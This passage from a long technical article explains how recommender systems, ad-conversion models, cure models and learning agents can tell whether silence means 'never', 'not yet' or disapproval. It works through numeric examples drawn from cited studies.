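Suppose a streaming service has displayed a thriller to a viewer six times and she has never clicked on it. Her other viewing, and that of people with similar tastes, suggests a score of 0.8, and this evidence weighs as much as three ignored items at full weight. Adding the non-click as a zero with weight c gives

score = (3 × 0.8 + c × 0) / (3 + c)

Real systems estimate everything together, but this simplified version is enough to show what the weight does.

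In Hu and colleagues' method, c is 1 and the score falls to 0.60. For the exposure model, let μ be 0.5 and the variance of the bell curve be 0.1. N is then about 0.051, which gives a 4.9% probability that she saw the film. With c = 0.049, the score hardly changes. For impression discounting, suppose d is 0.5 after six showings. Two other films have scores of 0.7 and 0.5 under all three methods.

| Method | Thriller's score | Its position among the three films |
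|---|---|---|
| Exposure model | 0.79 | first |
| Weak negative | 0.60 | second |
| Impression discounting | 0.40 | third |

A 4.9% probability of exposure looks too low for a thriller that the service displayed six times. A developer with display records could raise μ to 0.95. The probability that she saw the thriller would still be only 49%, because the model predicts that she would like it. Its score would be 0.69, just behind the film with 0.7. If the predicted preference had been 0.1, the original μ of 0.5 would have given a 55% probability that she saw the thriller.

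The best treatment depends on why she didn't click. The exposure model fits best if she never scrolled down to the thriller, and the discount fits best if she looked at it six times and decided against it. But if she is saving it for the weekend, the discount may push it off the screen before Saturday.

### Why people ignored a film

Qian Zhao and colleagues asked users of a live film recommender about this in *Interpreting user inaction in recommender systems* (2018). After a certain number of interactions with the site, registered users could choose to answer questions about a film that the site had displayed and they had not acted on. IntoTheMinds' *Recommendation systems* lists the results:

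| Reason | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Did not notice the film | 38.6% |
| Not now | 18.2% |
| Had already watched it | 14.6% |
| Other films were better | 9.5% |
| Would look into it later | 6.9% |
| Would not enjoy it | 5.8% |
| Had already decided to watch it | 5.8% |

Only the people who expected not to enjoy the film were clearly refusing it. "Not now", "would look into it later" and "had already decided to watch it" are closer to deferral. Together, these three reasons make up 30.9% of all answers, or about five for every refusal, and about half of the answers from people who noticed the film. Someone who had already watched the film might decline to see it again and still love films like it, so a system that counts their lack of response as dislike could wrongly learn that they dislike similar films.

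These proportions probably don't apply to other settings. The site had already picked films to suit each user, which likely explains why few people expected to dislike them. A random selection would presumably have produced more refusals. The answers also describe intentions, and someone can sincerely plan to do something later and never do it, as the students with the $5 questionnaire showed.

Users' other behaviour gave some clues to why they ignored a film. According to IntoTheMinds, the more likely a user was to rate a film, the more likely they were to have already watched it and the less likely they were to be planning to look into it later. In tests on past data, *Interpreting user inaction in recommender systems* found that modelling these reasons helped predict what users would do and when to recommend a film.

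### Ignored films as training examples

If so few ignored films are refusals, training a system to treat them all as refusals should make its recommendations worse. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the MovieLens records in their 2019 study. They trained some models to treat films that users had ignored on the screen as rejected, and others to treat randomly picked films as rejected.

They also compared a yes-or-no model, which predicts separately for each film whether the user will act on it, with a pairwise model, which learns only that the user preferred a film they acted on to one they didn't. The pairwise model uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models for language models.

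The results below are mean average precision scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the films a user later acted on appear near the top of a list of eight.

| Model | Trained on ignored films | Trained on random films |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 0.0006 | 0.104 |
| Pairwise | 0.114 | 0.106 |

The yes-or-no model learned almost nothing useful from ignored films, while the pairwise model did slightly better with them than with random ones. This is probably because the site mostly displays good films. A yes-or-no model trained only on those has no examples of the poor films in the rest of the catalogue, so it can't learn to rank them low. The pairwise model assumes only that the user liked one displayed film better than another at the time.

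Ignored films were most useful for ordering a list of good candidates. A stronger model trained on random films scored 0.119 by itself and 0.140 when the pairwise model reordered its suggestions. The ignored films evidently contained information about taste, even though most were probably not refusals.

Newer methods try to learn more from silence without deciding beforehand what it means. Lin (2024) describes ReCRec, which extracts preference signals from unclicked items and outperformed earlier methods on real and partly simulated data. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, proposes a system that starts with no fixed link between a user's behaviour and satisfaction, and learns a personalized one. This might suit the social media users in Li and colleagues' interviews who skipped videos they normally enjoy, since a skip means something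 different for them than for most people.

### When to show an item again

Repeated silence should be more informative than a single silence, and records from a news service support this up to a point. Ma, Liu and Shen (2016), in *User Fatigue in Online News Recommendation*, analysed four weeks of activity by a million randomly chosen users of Bing Now, which displayed 15 news headlines on the search engine's home page. Users who returned within two hours saw an average of 11 of the same headlines.

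The click rate fell quickly as the number of earlier showings rose. It fell most steeply among the people who clicked on news most often. The pattern was similar for men and women, across age groups and across subjects from sport to politics. Some of the decline may have other causes, since news goes stale and people who open the home page many times a day may be there to search.

Ma and colleagues found that repeated headlines should sometimes be ranked higher. The more often a person had clicked on a headline, the more likely they were to click on it again. Heavy users who had clicked on the same headline five times in a row were over ten times as likely to click again as those who had clicked once. Bing Now headlines led to search results about an event, so people could return to the same headline for updates, such as the latest news on a missing aircraft. But a single earlier click went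 with more later clicks among light users and fewer among medium and heavy users.

The case for promotion therefore rests mainly on headlines that people had clicked, and it doesn't justify promoting ones they had ignored. A possible exception is a headline that was hard to see the first time. Only the first eight headlines were visible without scrolling, and clicks dropped sharply from the eighth position to the ninth. When a headline moved to first place on its second showing, heavy and medium users clicked on it more if it had first appeared further down, perhaps because they hadn't noticed it before. Light users showed the opposite pattern, possibly because Bing Now ranked headlines mainly by popularity, so a low position was also a sign of a less appealing story.

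Clicks fell much more slowly when users repeatedly saw the same category than when they repeatedly saw the same headline. Someone who ignores a football story ten times has probably had enough of that story, but may still want to read about football. Ma and colleagues gave a ranking system information about earlier showings and clicks for both categories and headlines, which improved its results by up to 15% for all users and 34% for heavy users.

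### When a click is a "no"

Systems that learn from ignored items usually treat clicks as the reliable part of the data. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that many clicks are also ambiguous. The paper uses "hesitation" for when a person is unsure whether an item interests them and needs more time or information to decide. If the person then explores the item, loses interest and feels they have wasted their time, the paper calls this "tolerance".

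They surveyed users of CSDN, a Chinese website for software developers, twice, and received 6,644 and 3,864 responses. Excluding people who were unaware of recommender systems in their daily lives left 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the first survey, 94% had hesitated over a recommendation, and 90% agreed that clicking on a product and then doing nothing more implies a lack of true interest. In the second, 59% felt frustrated or annoyed, or that they had wasted their time, when they spent a long time on something that turned out not to interest them. The questions were leading because they described the behaviour and then asked whether it meant a lack of interest. The answers are better evidence that people recognize the experience than of how often it happens.

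Zou and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in records from the shopping site Taobao and the video app Kuaishou. On Taobao, they measured tolerance by how often people clicked on products without saving or buying them, and people with high tolerance were more likely to be less active the following week. This finding is weaker than it looks because activity meant the number of products a person clicked on, so anyone who had an unusually busy week of browsing would tend to score high on tolerance and then return to normal. The Kuaishou result avoids this problem because tolerance there meant watching a smaller share of each video. Higher tolerance was also associated with a decline in activity on Kuaishou, but people who are losing interest in an app for other reasons would watch less of each video too.

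A field test on a Chinese video platform provides better evidence. The platform had counted every click as a positive example. In the test, a click counted as fully positive only if the person watched more of the video than their average. The system treated shorter views as negatives for two groups of users. For two other groups, it treated them as weak positives and gave them less weight the further they fell below the person's average. Each group had 80,000 users and a control group of similar size, and each test lasted seven days.

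The share of users who came back the next day rose by an average of 0.67% and 0.36% in the first two groups, and by 0.15% and 0.58% in the other two. Daily results varied widely, ranging in one group from a fall of 1.82% to a rise of 2.70%. Still, all four averages and 21 of the 28 daily comparisons were positive, so there was probably a small real gain. Total time on the platform fell by between 1.18% and 1.77% in three of the groups and was almost unchanged in the fourth.

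The test doesn't show that every short view was a refusal. The threshold is a person's own average, so even someone who enjoys everything they watch will have many views below it. The new rule also still counted videos that nobody clicked as negative, so it didn't change how silence was treated.

### Buttons for "no" and "later"

A platform could avoid some of this guesswork by giving people a way to state what they mean. A "Not interested" button comes closest to recording a refusal, although it does not show whether the person objects to the item, the subject or the source. "Save for later" records a deferral, and a snooze button, which hides a source for a fixed period, also sets a date for the next attempt.

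In Zou and colleagues' surveys, 65% of respondents said they use the "Not Interested" button on unwanted products, and 70% said they simply swipe past them. The 65% figure doesn't measure how many unwanted recommendations get an explicit "no", because someone who has pressed the button only once can truthfully say they use it.

In principle, a "no" button also changes what a system can infer from silence. Pérez Maurera and colleagues describe an advertising system in which users can click on an advert or dismiss it. One part of the system predicts clicks and counts an ignored advert as negative. Another predicts dismissals and counts the same advert as positive because the user did not dismiss it. The system can therefore rank an ignored advert below a clicked one and above a dismissed one. How much it can infer from an ignored advert depends on how often people use the button. If only 2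 in 100 people who would refuse an advert dismiss it, and nobody else does, the absence of a dismissal lowers the odds of refusal by only 2%.

People also have little reason to press a button that doesn't work. *Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla, 2022) tested YouTube's controls with about 22,700 volunteers who installed a browser extension. It measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to ones a volunteer had rejected, and compared this with a control group whose rejections never reached YouTube. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, but "Not interested" prevented only 11%. YouTube replied that it deliberately doesn't let its controls block whole topics or viewpoints. The dispute is therefore partly about what the button means, since a volunteer may have wanted to refuse a subject while YouTube recorded an objection to one video. The results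 describe YouTube as it was in 2022.

Saving an item helps the user immediately, whatever the recommender does with the information. Joachims (2015) describes shortlists, temporary lists of items such as films that a person is considering. The list means they don't have to remember the candidates, and the system gets extra training data as a by-product.

A system loses much of the information about timing if it then treats saving an item as ordinary approval. Zhao and colleagues counted both adding a film to a wishlist and rating it highly as positive actions, and Zou and colleagues treated adding a product to the favourites on Taobao as a strong sign of interest. Both choices are reasonable for estimating taste, but neither distinguishes wanting something now from wanting it later. If a film has been on a wishlist for a year, the user may still plan to watch it, or may have lost interest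 without removing it.

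## Can data separate "never" from "not yet"?

A film left on a wishlist for a year poses much the same problem that cancer researchers have worked on since the 1940s. A patient who is well five years after treatment may be cured or may relapse next year, and the medical record looks the same in both cases. Statisticians call such a record censored, meaning that observation ended before the event happened, so nobody knows whether it would have happened later. The record of an offer that has gone unanswered for ten days is also censored.

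Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace the usual approach to Boag (1949), who had follow-up data on 121 women with breast cancer. Boag assumed that treatment had permanently cured some of them and that the others would die of the disease unless something else killed them first. He jointly estimated the proportion cured and the pattern of survival times among the uncured. Maller and colleagues estimate from his data that 30% were cured, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 48%.

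### Ten silent days

This is called a mixture cure model, and the same arithmetic works for unanswered offers. Suppose a share p of users will eventually accept the calendar offer and the rest never will. Among those who will, F(t) is the share who have accepted by day t. To keep the example simple, nobody sends an explicit "no". The share of all users who are still silent on day t is then

S(t) = (1 − p) + p(1 − F(t))

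where 1 − p is "never" and p(1 − F(t)) is "not yet". Dividing the "not yet" part by the total gives the chance that someone who has been silent until day t will still accept:

P(will accept | silent until t) = p(1 − F(t)) / (1 − p + p(1 − F(t)))

Doctors usually want the complement, the chance that a patient who has stayed well up to time t is cured. The event in their data is a relapse or death, so a "cured" patient corresponds to a user who never accepts.

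Suppose a share p = 0.3 of users will eventually accept, with exponential delays of mean m, so that 1 − F(t) = exp(−t/m). If the mean delay is 5 days, then on day 10, users who have yet to accept but eventually will make up 0.3 × exp(−2) = 0.041 of the total. Users who never will make up 0.7, so the chance that a silent user will still accept is 0.041 / 0.741, or about 5%. If the mean delay is 20 days, that chance is about 21%.

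| Days of silence | Chance of acceptance, mean delay 5 days | Chance of acceptance, mean delay 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 21% |
| 20 | 1% | 14% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 9% |

As with pauses in conversation, whether a delay is long depends on how quickly people usually respond. Ten days is long for people who usually answer within a week but short for people who usually take a month.

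These percentages describe a group. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, advise against using a cure model to classify individual patients, because nobody observes who is cured. The 70% who never accept include people who refused, people who missed the message, and people who forgot about it but would say yes to a reminder.

### Whether and when

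Online advertisers face this problem with every click. Many of them pay only if a click leads to a purchase or another agreed action, called a conversion. The company placing the adverts has to learn to predict how likely that is from logs in which many recent clicks have not led to a conversion yet. In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) examined public logs from the advertising company Criteo. About 30% of conversions came within an hour of the click, but half took more than a day and 13% took more than two weeks. Waiting for all of them would leave the company with an outdated model, because new campaigns start all the time.

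Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) introduced the method that most later work builds on. It trains two models together, one for whether a person will convert and one for when:

1. For each click, the log holds a list x of facts about the person and the advert. It also holds the delay d if the click has converted, or the time a since the click if it has not.
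2. A logistic regression turns x into p(x), the probability that the click ever leads to a conversion.
3. A second model turns x into λ(x), the daily rate at which eventual converters convert. The delays are assumed to be exponential, with mean 1/λ(x).
4. A click that converted after d days has likelihood p · λ · exp(−λd). A click that is still silent after a days has likelihood 1 − p + p · exp(−λa), which is S(t) again.
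5. Training adjusts both models to make the whole log as probable as possible.
6. The company keeps the model for p(x) and discards the one for delays.

The program can carry out step 5 by alternating between two tasks. It uses the formula for silent users to estimate how likely each silent click is to convert, then refits both models, counting that click partly as a yes and partly as a no. With p at 0.3 and a mean delay of 5 days, a click that has been silent for an hour still has a 29.8% chance of converting, so it provides almost no evidence against the advert. After three weeks the chance is 0.6%, and the click counts almost entirely as a no.

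The Criteo logs cover two months of clicks and record conversions for up to 30 days after each click. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, explain that a model will underestimate the conversion rate if it assumes that every click with no recorded conversion will never convert. They add that Chapelle's model is slow to fit and that its accuracy was unknown when delays were not exponential.

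In *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) used the same logs to compare his method with a naive model, which ignores delays, and with their own model, which lets delays follow any pattern. The scores below are log losses, where lower values mean better predicted probabilities.

| Method | All campaigns | Recent campaigns only |
|---|---|---|
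| Naive model | 0.357 | 0.282 |
| Chapelle's model | 0.345 | 0.369 |
| Free-form delays | 0.344 | 0.258 |

Chapelle's model beat the naive one across all campaigns but did much worse on recent ones. Each training set covered only three days, very little time to learn about delays that can last weeks. The test is also a poor guide to eventual conversions because Yoshikawa and Imai counted a click as negative if the purchase came after the short test period. A model that correctly predicted a purchase two weeks later therefore got a worse score.

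### Better delays and better labels

Assuming exponential delays is convenient but often wrong. Yasui and colleagues found a 24-hour cycle in the Criteo delays, because people shop at similar times each day, and the cycle differed between campaigns. In *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021), Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues report that delays also differ between advertisers, have a long tail and change over time. Yoshikawa and Imai's model places a row of points along the time axis and learns how likely a conversion is near each one, so it can reproduce several peaks, whereas an exponential curve can only fall.

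Yasui and colleagues instead train an ordinary model on the labels available today but give each example a weight. A converted click gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that an eventual conversion would have shown up by now. A silent click gets 1 minus the probability that it will still convert. In the example with a mean delay of 20 days, a conversion seen by day 10 counts as 2.5 examples, to make up for those still to come, and a silent click counts as 0.79. To estimate the weights, they pick an earlier date in the log, pretend the data ended there, and check which of the clicks that were silent on that date converted afterwards. This works if enough time has passed since that date for nearly all the conversions to arrive. The method outperformed the existing one in tests on past data and in a live test.

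Other systems update their models continuously and can't wait even a day. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019), a Twitter paper, describes a method that records every new item immediately as a "no" and adds a second copy marked "yes" if the person responds later. If 30 of 100 people respond, the system has 130 examples, of which 30 (23%) are marked "yes". If q is the "yes" rate in this duplicated data, the true rate is q / (1 − q), which here gives 0.23 / 0.77, or 30%.

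Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Real Negatives Matter*, noticed that such a scheme confirms only the conversions. They therefore also add a second copy of each click that has not converted when the time for converting runs out, so that every click appears twice. In Alibaba's advertising system, this raised conversion rates by more than 6% in several settings.

Gu and colleagues can call these clicks "real negatives" because advertisers and platforms agree on an attribution window, such as seven days, after which a purchase doesn't count as a result of the click. This window corresponds to the horizon H in the definition of refusal. Once a company fixes H and waits that long, it knows whether a response came in time, but not why a person stayed silent or whether they would respond later.

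Researchers have since extended the method to harder outcomes. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) predicts how much people spend. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) covers delays that follow one another. A buyer can return a purchase weeks later, so even a "yes" may be provisional. *TWICE* (2026) uses two clocks and two windows to handle conversions over long horizons.

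*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) measures how much of the uncertainty about the eventual answers is resolved by the time the observation window closes, using both the answers and the silences. In the calendar example with a mean delay of 5 days, only 26% of users have accepted by day 10, but about 74% of the original uncertainty is resolved, because most of the remaining silences are almost certainly "never". With a mean delay of 20 days, only about 27% of the uncertainty is resolved by then.

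Both figures assume that p and the delay pattern are known. Gaikwad's guarantees of what a learner can achieve similarly assume that the learner already has the correct probability for each silent case. The paper leaves open when a learner could estimate those probabilities from censored data.

### Two populations with the same records

Suppose again that 30% of users can ever accept and that their mean delay is 5 days. By day 10, 26% of all users have accepted and 74% are silent.

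Now imagine a different population in which everyone eventually accepts. In the first ten days, the same share accepts each day as before. The other 74% accept between day 40 and day 60, perhaps because a busy quarter has ended. An assistant that stops observing on day 10 would collect the same records from both populations, but the chance that a user who is still silent then will later accept is 5% in the first population and 100% in the second.

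The data fit many populations equally well, from one where no silent user will ever accept to one where all of them eventually will. If R is the share of users who have accepted so far, and p is the share who will ever accept, then p can be any value from R to 1, and the chance that a silent user will eventually accept is (p − R) / (1 − R).

| Share who will ever accept | Accepted by day 10 | Chance that a silent user will still accept |
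|---|---|---|
| 26% | 26% | 0% |
| 30% | 26% | 5% |
| 50% | 26% | 32% |
| 100% | 26% | 100% |

A larger sample doesn't help. Data from a million users would show very precisely that 26% had accepted by day 10, but would still give no evidence about day 50. Statisticians say that p is not identifiable from these records, because different values of p predict exactly the same data.

Chapelle's model still produces a single answer because it assumes exponential delays. Under that assumption, how quickly acceptances slow in the first ten days determines how many will come later, so a late wave is impossible. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that a mixture cure model with a common delay curve can be mathematically identifiable but not estimable from a particular dataset because the observation period was too short.

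Even if the exponential assumption is right, a short window can leave the answer very uncertain. Suppose 10,000 users are observed for one day. If 30% will ever accept, with a mean delay of 5 days, about 285 will have accepted after twelve hours and 544 after a day. If all of them will eventually accept, with a mean delay of about 18 days, about 276 will have accepted after twelve hours and 544 after a day. The nine-person difference at twelve hours is smaller than ordinary chance variation, so these counts can't reliably show whether most users will never accept or all of them eventually will. Maller and colleagues describe this as near non-identifiability, in which a wide range of values fits the data almost equally well.

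### Has observation gone on long enough?

Medical statisticians usually start with a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of people who have not yet had the event at each time. The curve starts at 100%, and each time someone has the event, its height is multiplied by the share of people still under observation who did not have it at that moment. Someone who leaves the study drops out of later calculations without lowering the curve. If events stop, the curve levels off, and the height of this plateau estimates the share who will never have the event.

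The estimate is reliable only with sufficient follow-up. Strictly defined, this means the longest possible observation time is at least as long as the longest possible delay among people who will have the event. If it is shorter, the plateau includes some of the "not yet" group, and the estimate of "never" is too high.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues analyse a leukaemia trial in which 261 adults received the same treatment. Of these, 174 died, relapsed or failed to reach remission. The last of these events came 4.6 years after the patient entered the trial, while the longest follow-up was 7.3 years. The event-free survival curve levelled off at 33%.

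The test for sufficient follow-up compares the final 2.7 years, which had no events, with the 2.7 years just before the last event, which had 19. If patients were still relapsing at close to that rate when observation ended, 2.7 years without an event would be very unlikely. Follow-up counts as sufficient if the earlier period has more than 9.41 events, so the trial passed easily.

A fitted cure model gave a consistent result, estimating that only 0.2% of uncured patients would still be event-free after 7.3 years. Putting the model's figures into the formula for silent users gives a chance of about 0.4% that a patient who was still well at that point would later have an event. When Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling at the end.

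A plateau can also depend on how the data was collected. Researchers followed 48 transplant patients at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital actively for one year and passively after that, for at most 1.6 years. The data from the first year alone supported a cured group, meaning patients who would never have the event, but the full data gave little support for one. An assistant's log could be misleading in a similar way if people turned off its notifications after a week, because later silences would partly reflect the settings. The standard calculations also assume that people leave observation for reasons unrelated to when they would have had the event. Someone who uninstalls the assistant because they dislike its offers violates that assumption.

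Statisticians disagree about whether a test should presume that follow-up was too short and require evidence that it was long enough, or do the reverse. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, consider it safer to presume that follow-up was too short, since wrongly trusting a plateau leads to wrong conclusions about who is cured. They also find the strict definition of sufficient follow-up unrealistic, because cancer can return after 20 years, though it rarely does. They call follow-up "practically" sufficient if only a small share of the eventual events, such as 1%, would happen after the study ends.

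*A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimate of how much longer to observe. Its method fits a cure model and calculates when the number of people still to have the event will fall below a chosen tolerance. In the calendar example, 99% of eventual acceptances arrive within 23 days if the mean delay is 5 days, and within 92 days if it is 20. These times are accurate only if the fitted delay pattern is accurate.

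None of these tests can rule out a late wave of acceptances. Yuen and Musta's test assumes that events do not become more frequent towards the end of the study. The researcher must also use knowledge from outside the data to choose a time after which an event is almost impossible. Doctors can defend such a choice for leukaemia because they know a good deal about when it returns. But people who put off an offer often wait for something specific, such as payday, the end of term or a colleague's return, so their acceptances would arrive together after a convincing plateau. A developer who wants to treat a plateau as "never" therefore needs to know what people might be waiting for.

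### What a second request reveals

Waiting longer helps only if people will eventually answer the original message, and someone who has forgotten it may never do so. Survey researchers therefore contact people again and record which attempt produced each answer. They call these records callback data.

Suppose an assistant asks 1,000 users whether they want it to rearrange their meetings, and repeats the question a week later to everyone who did not reply.

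| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first request | 300 | 100 |
| Answered the second request | 80 | 40 |

The other 480 users never answered. Among those who did, 73% said yes, but the share fell from 75% in the first round to 67% in the second. This suggests that the silent users are less keen, but it doesn't show how much less. The table supplies only four numbers, too few to determine the five unknowns: the share of all users who want the service, and the response rates in each round of those who want it and those who don't.

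Miao and co-authors close the gap with an assumption they call "stableness of resistance". Response rates may change from one request to the next, but the link between a person's answer and their tendency to respond stays the same. Specifically, the odds that a user who wants the service will respond, divided by the odds for a user who doesn't, must be equal in both rounds.

The condition holds only if 500 of the 1,000 users want the service and 500 don't. In the first round, 60% of those who want it and 20% of those who don't responded. Their odds of responding were 1.5 and 0.25, a ratio of 6. In the second round, 80 of the remaining 200 and 40 of the remaining 400 responded, or 40% and 10%. The odds were 0.67 and 0.11, again a ratio of 6. The 480 users who stayed silent therefore include 120 who want the service and 360 who don't, a yes rate of 25%, compared with 73% among those who answered.

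The result doesn't show which users make up the 120, and it depends entirely on the assumption, which two rounds of data cannot test. A third request would allow a test. It would add two counts and two unknown response rates, so applying the assumption to that round too would give one more equation than the calculation needs. If no single division of the users then fitted all three rounds, the assumption would be false.

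The method also requires that asking people doesn't change their answers. Suppose 20 users who don't want the service say yes to the second request just to stop the messages. Second-round acceptances rise from 80 to 100, and the estimated number of users who want the service rises from 500 to about 639. The estimate grows by far more than 20 because each late "yes" is counted as a sign of many more among the silent users. Reminders could also bias the result by annoying people. If those who don't want the service become especially unlikely to reply, the ratio changes between rounds.

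A developer could check for such effects by randomly choosing some users to receive their first request in the second week. Their answers would show how people respond then without an earlier request. If the repeated question produced more acceptances overall than a first question asked that week, the developer would still have to find out whether the earlier message had informed people or worn them down.

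### Preferences that change

All these models place each person in a group at the start and leave them there. According to Safari and colleagues, Chapelle's model assumes that the true probability of conversion is fixed over time and that a conversion can't be undone. But people's wishes can change. A user who likes a crowded calendar may want free mornings after having a child or changing jobs.

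Suppose each user in the "never" group has a 0.5% chance per day of starting to want the offer. About 14% of them will want it within a month and 84% within a year. Lengthening the horizon from a month to a year would reclassify most of the group from refusals to deferrals, although none of them was waiting for anything when the offer arrived and an honest answer would have been "no". The data would show a plateau with a slight downward slope, which would be hard to detect in a short study.

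Users can also lose interest before they respond. Suppose users mean to accept an offer, with an average delay of 20 days, but lose interest after 10 days on average. If both delays are exponential, the chance that a user accepts before losing interest is (1/20) / (1/20 + 1/10), or one third. The other two thirds would appear in the log as people who never accepted, even though a reminder on the third day might have reached most of them in time. If accepting took 5 days on average instead, perhaps because the assistant had made it easier, two thirds would accept. The share p then depends on the delay as well as on what people want, so a developer can't reuse an old estimate of it after changing the offer or its timing.

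For people like these, it is more useful to estimate the chance that they would accept if asked on a particular day. A developer could measure this directly for a group by sending first requests at random times, without deciding whether anyone's earlier silence meant "never" or "not yet".

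## What does a trainer's silence teach a learning agent?

People who train a learning agent have agreed to watch it and respond, unlike a viewer who scrolls past a film or an employee who never returns a form. A trainer can reward each action, punish it or do nothing. We can usually be more confident that the trainer saw the action than that a user saw an output logged by a recommender, chatbot or code-completion tool. But the trainer's silence can mean opposite things. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and hardly ever punish, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, silence means the dog did well.

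### Silence as evidence

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues turned this observation into a probabilistic model in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). Loftin, Peng and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015). They use "training strategy" to mean a trainer's habit of rewarding, punishing or saying nothing after correct and incorrect actions.

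In the model, the trainer has a correct action in mind for every situation. The trainer first judges whether the agent's action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If the action seems correct, the trainer says nothing with probability μ₊ and otherwise rewards it. If it seems incorrect, the trainer says nothing with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. The probability of silence is therefore

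P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

For one simulated trainer, Loftin and colleagues set ε to 0.05, μ₊ to 0.1 and μ₋ to 0.9, so the trainer rewards most correct actions and ignores most incorrect ones. The probability of silence is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 after a correct action and 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 after an incorrect one. Silence is therefore evidence that the action was incorrect, because it is about six times as likely after an incorrect action as after a correct one. If μ₊ and μ₋ are swapped, the trainer punishes most incorrect actions and ignores most correct ones, and silence is about six times as likely after a correct action. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence is no evidence either way.

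Rewards and punishments are easier to interpret than silence. In this model, a reward favours "correct" over "incorrect" by (1 − ε) to ε, or 19 to 1 here, regardless of how often the trainer gives rewards.

### Learning with and without the trainer's strategy

Loftin and colleagues built two learning programs based on this model. Strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL) uses values of μ₊ and μ₋ that the developer supplies, while inferring SABL (I-SABL) estimates them during training.

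They tested both with people who trained a virtual dog to chase away rats. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. For each point, SABL starts with a 25% probability that any given direction is correct. Suppose a rat comes from the top, the dog runs left and the trainer does nothing. If the developer has configured SABL for the reward-giving trainer above, the probability that left is correct falls to about 5%, and the probability for each of the other directions rises to about 32%. If the developer has configured it for a trainer with the opposite habit, the same silence raises the probability for left to 67%.

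I-SABL can infer the trainer's habit from situations where explicit feedback has already shown the correct action. For example, if several rewards have established that the dog should run up when a rat comes from the top, the program can check what the trainer did when the dog ran elsewhere. If the trainer usually did nothing, silence probably indicates a mistake in other situations too.

The program starts with a random guess at the correct action for every situation. It weighs every possible combination of μ₊ and μ₋ by how well it explains the feedback so far, given that guess. Then, for each situation, it chooses the action a with the highest score,

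score(a) = α(rewards − punishments) + β(silences)

counting only the feedback that followed a in that situation. The weight β is positive if silence seems more common after correct actions and negative if it seems more common after mistakes. The program repeats these steps until its choices stop changing. If it had learned the reward-giving trainer's habits exactly, α and β would be in the proportion 2.94 to −1.82, so one reward would outweigh one silence but not two.

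### How people actually train

Loftin and colleagues counted a session as balanced if the trainer gave explicit feedback after more than half of both correct and incorrect actions. A reward-focused trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions but fewer than half of the incorrect ones. A punishment-focused trainer did the reverse, and an inactive trainer responded to fewer than half of each. The volunteers came from a university and two online dog-training communities. The paid workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs.

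| Training strategy | Silence suggests | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | little | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | a mistake | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | a correct action | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | little | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The volunteers' sessions came from only 105 people, so someone with a strong habit could count several times. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The paid workers earned a bonus if the agent reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything. The workers' figures also leave out sessions where the agent's accuracy stayed below 50%, so trainers whose silences hindered its learning could be missing. The workers trained an agent that looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, and its appearance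 made no significant difference to their strategy.

A default based on one group could therefore mislead an agent trained by another group. Suppose trainers respond 90% of the time where their strategy calls for a response and 10% of the time elsewhere, with an error rate of 0.05. Averaged over each group's mix of strategies, silence favours "incorrect" by about 3.5 to 1 for volunteers but only about 1.6 to 1 for paid workers.

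In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that treated feedback as numerical reward. SABL assumed a balanced trainer in this study and therefore ignored silence, so its advantage came from how it handled explicit feedback.

In the second volunteer study, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the same balanced version of SABL. Both took about the same time to get three quarters of the situations right. I-SABL pulled ahead only after that, when it had enough explicit feedback to infer the trainer's strategy. Many of these volunteers had trained dogs, so the study suited a program that can learn from withheld rewards. The study was also small, and only 26 of the 43 people who took part finished training at least one agent.

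In simulations of what happens when a developer supplies the wrong strategy, an agent moved around a 15-by-15 grid, and the trainer had one of 192 possible behaviours in mind. The figures are the average number of steps before the program identified that behaviour.

| Simulated trainer | SABL, correct strategy | I-SABL | SABL, assuming balanced | SABL, opposite strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 65 | 69 | 153 | failed in most runs |
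| Punishment-focused | 51 | 76 | 191 | failed in most runs |

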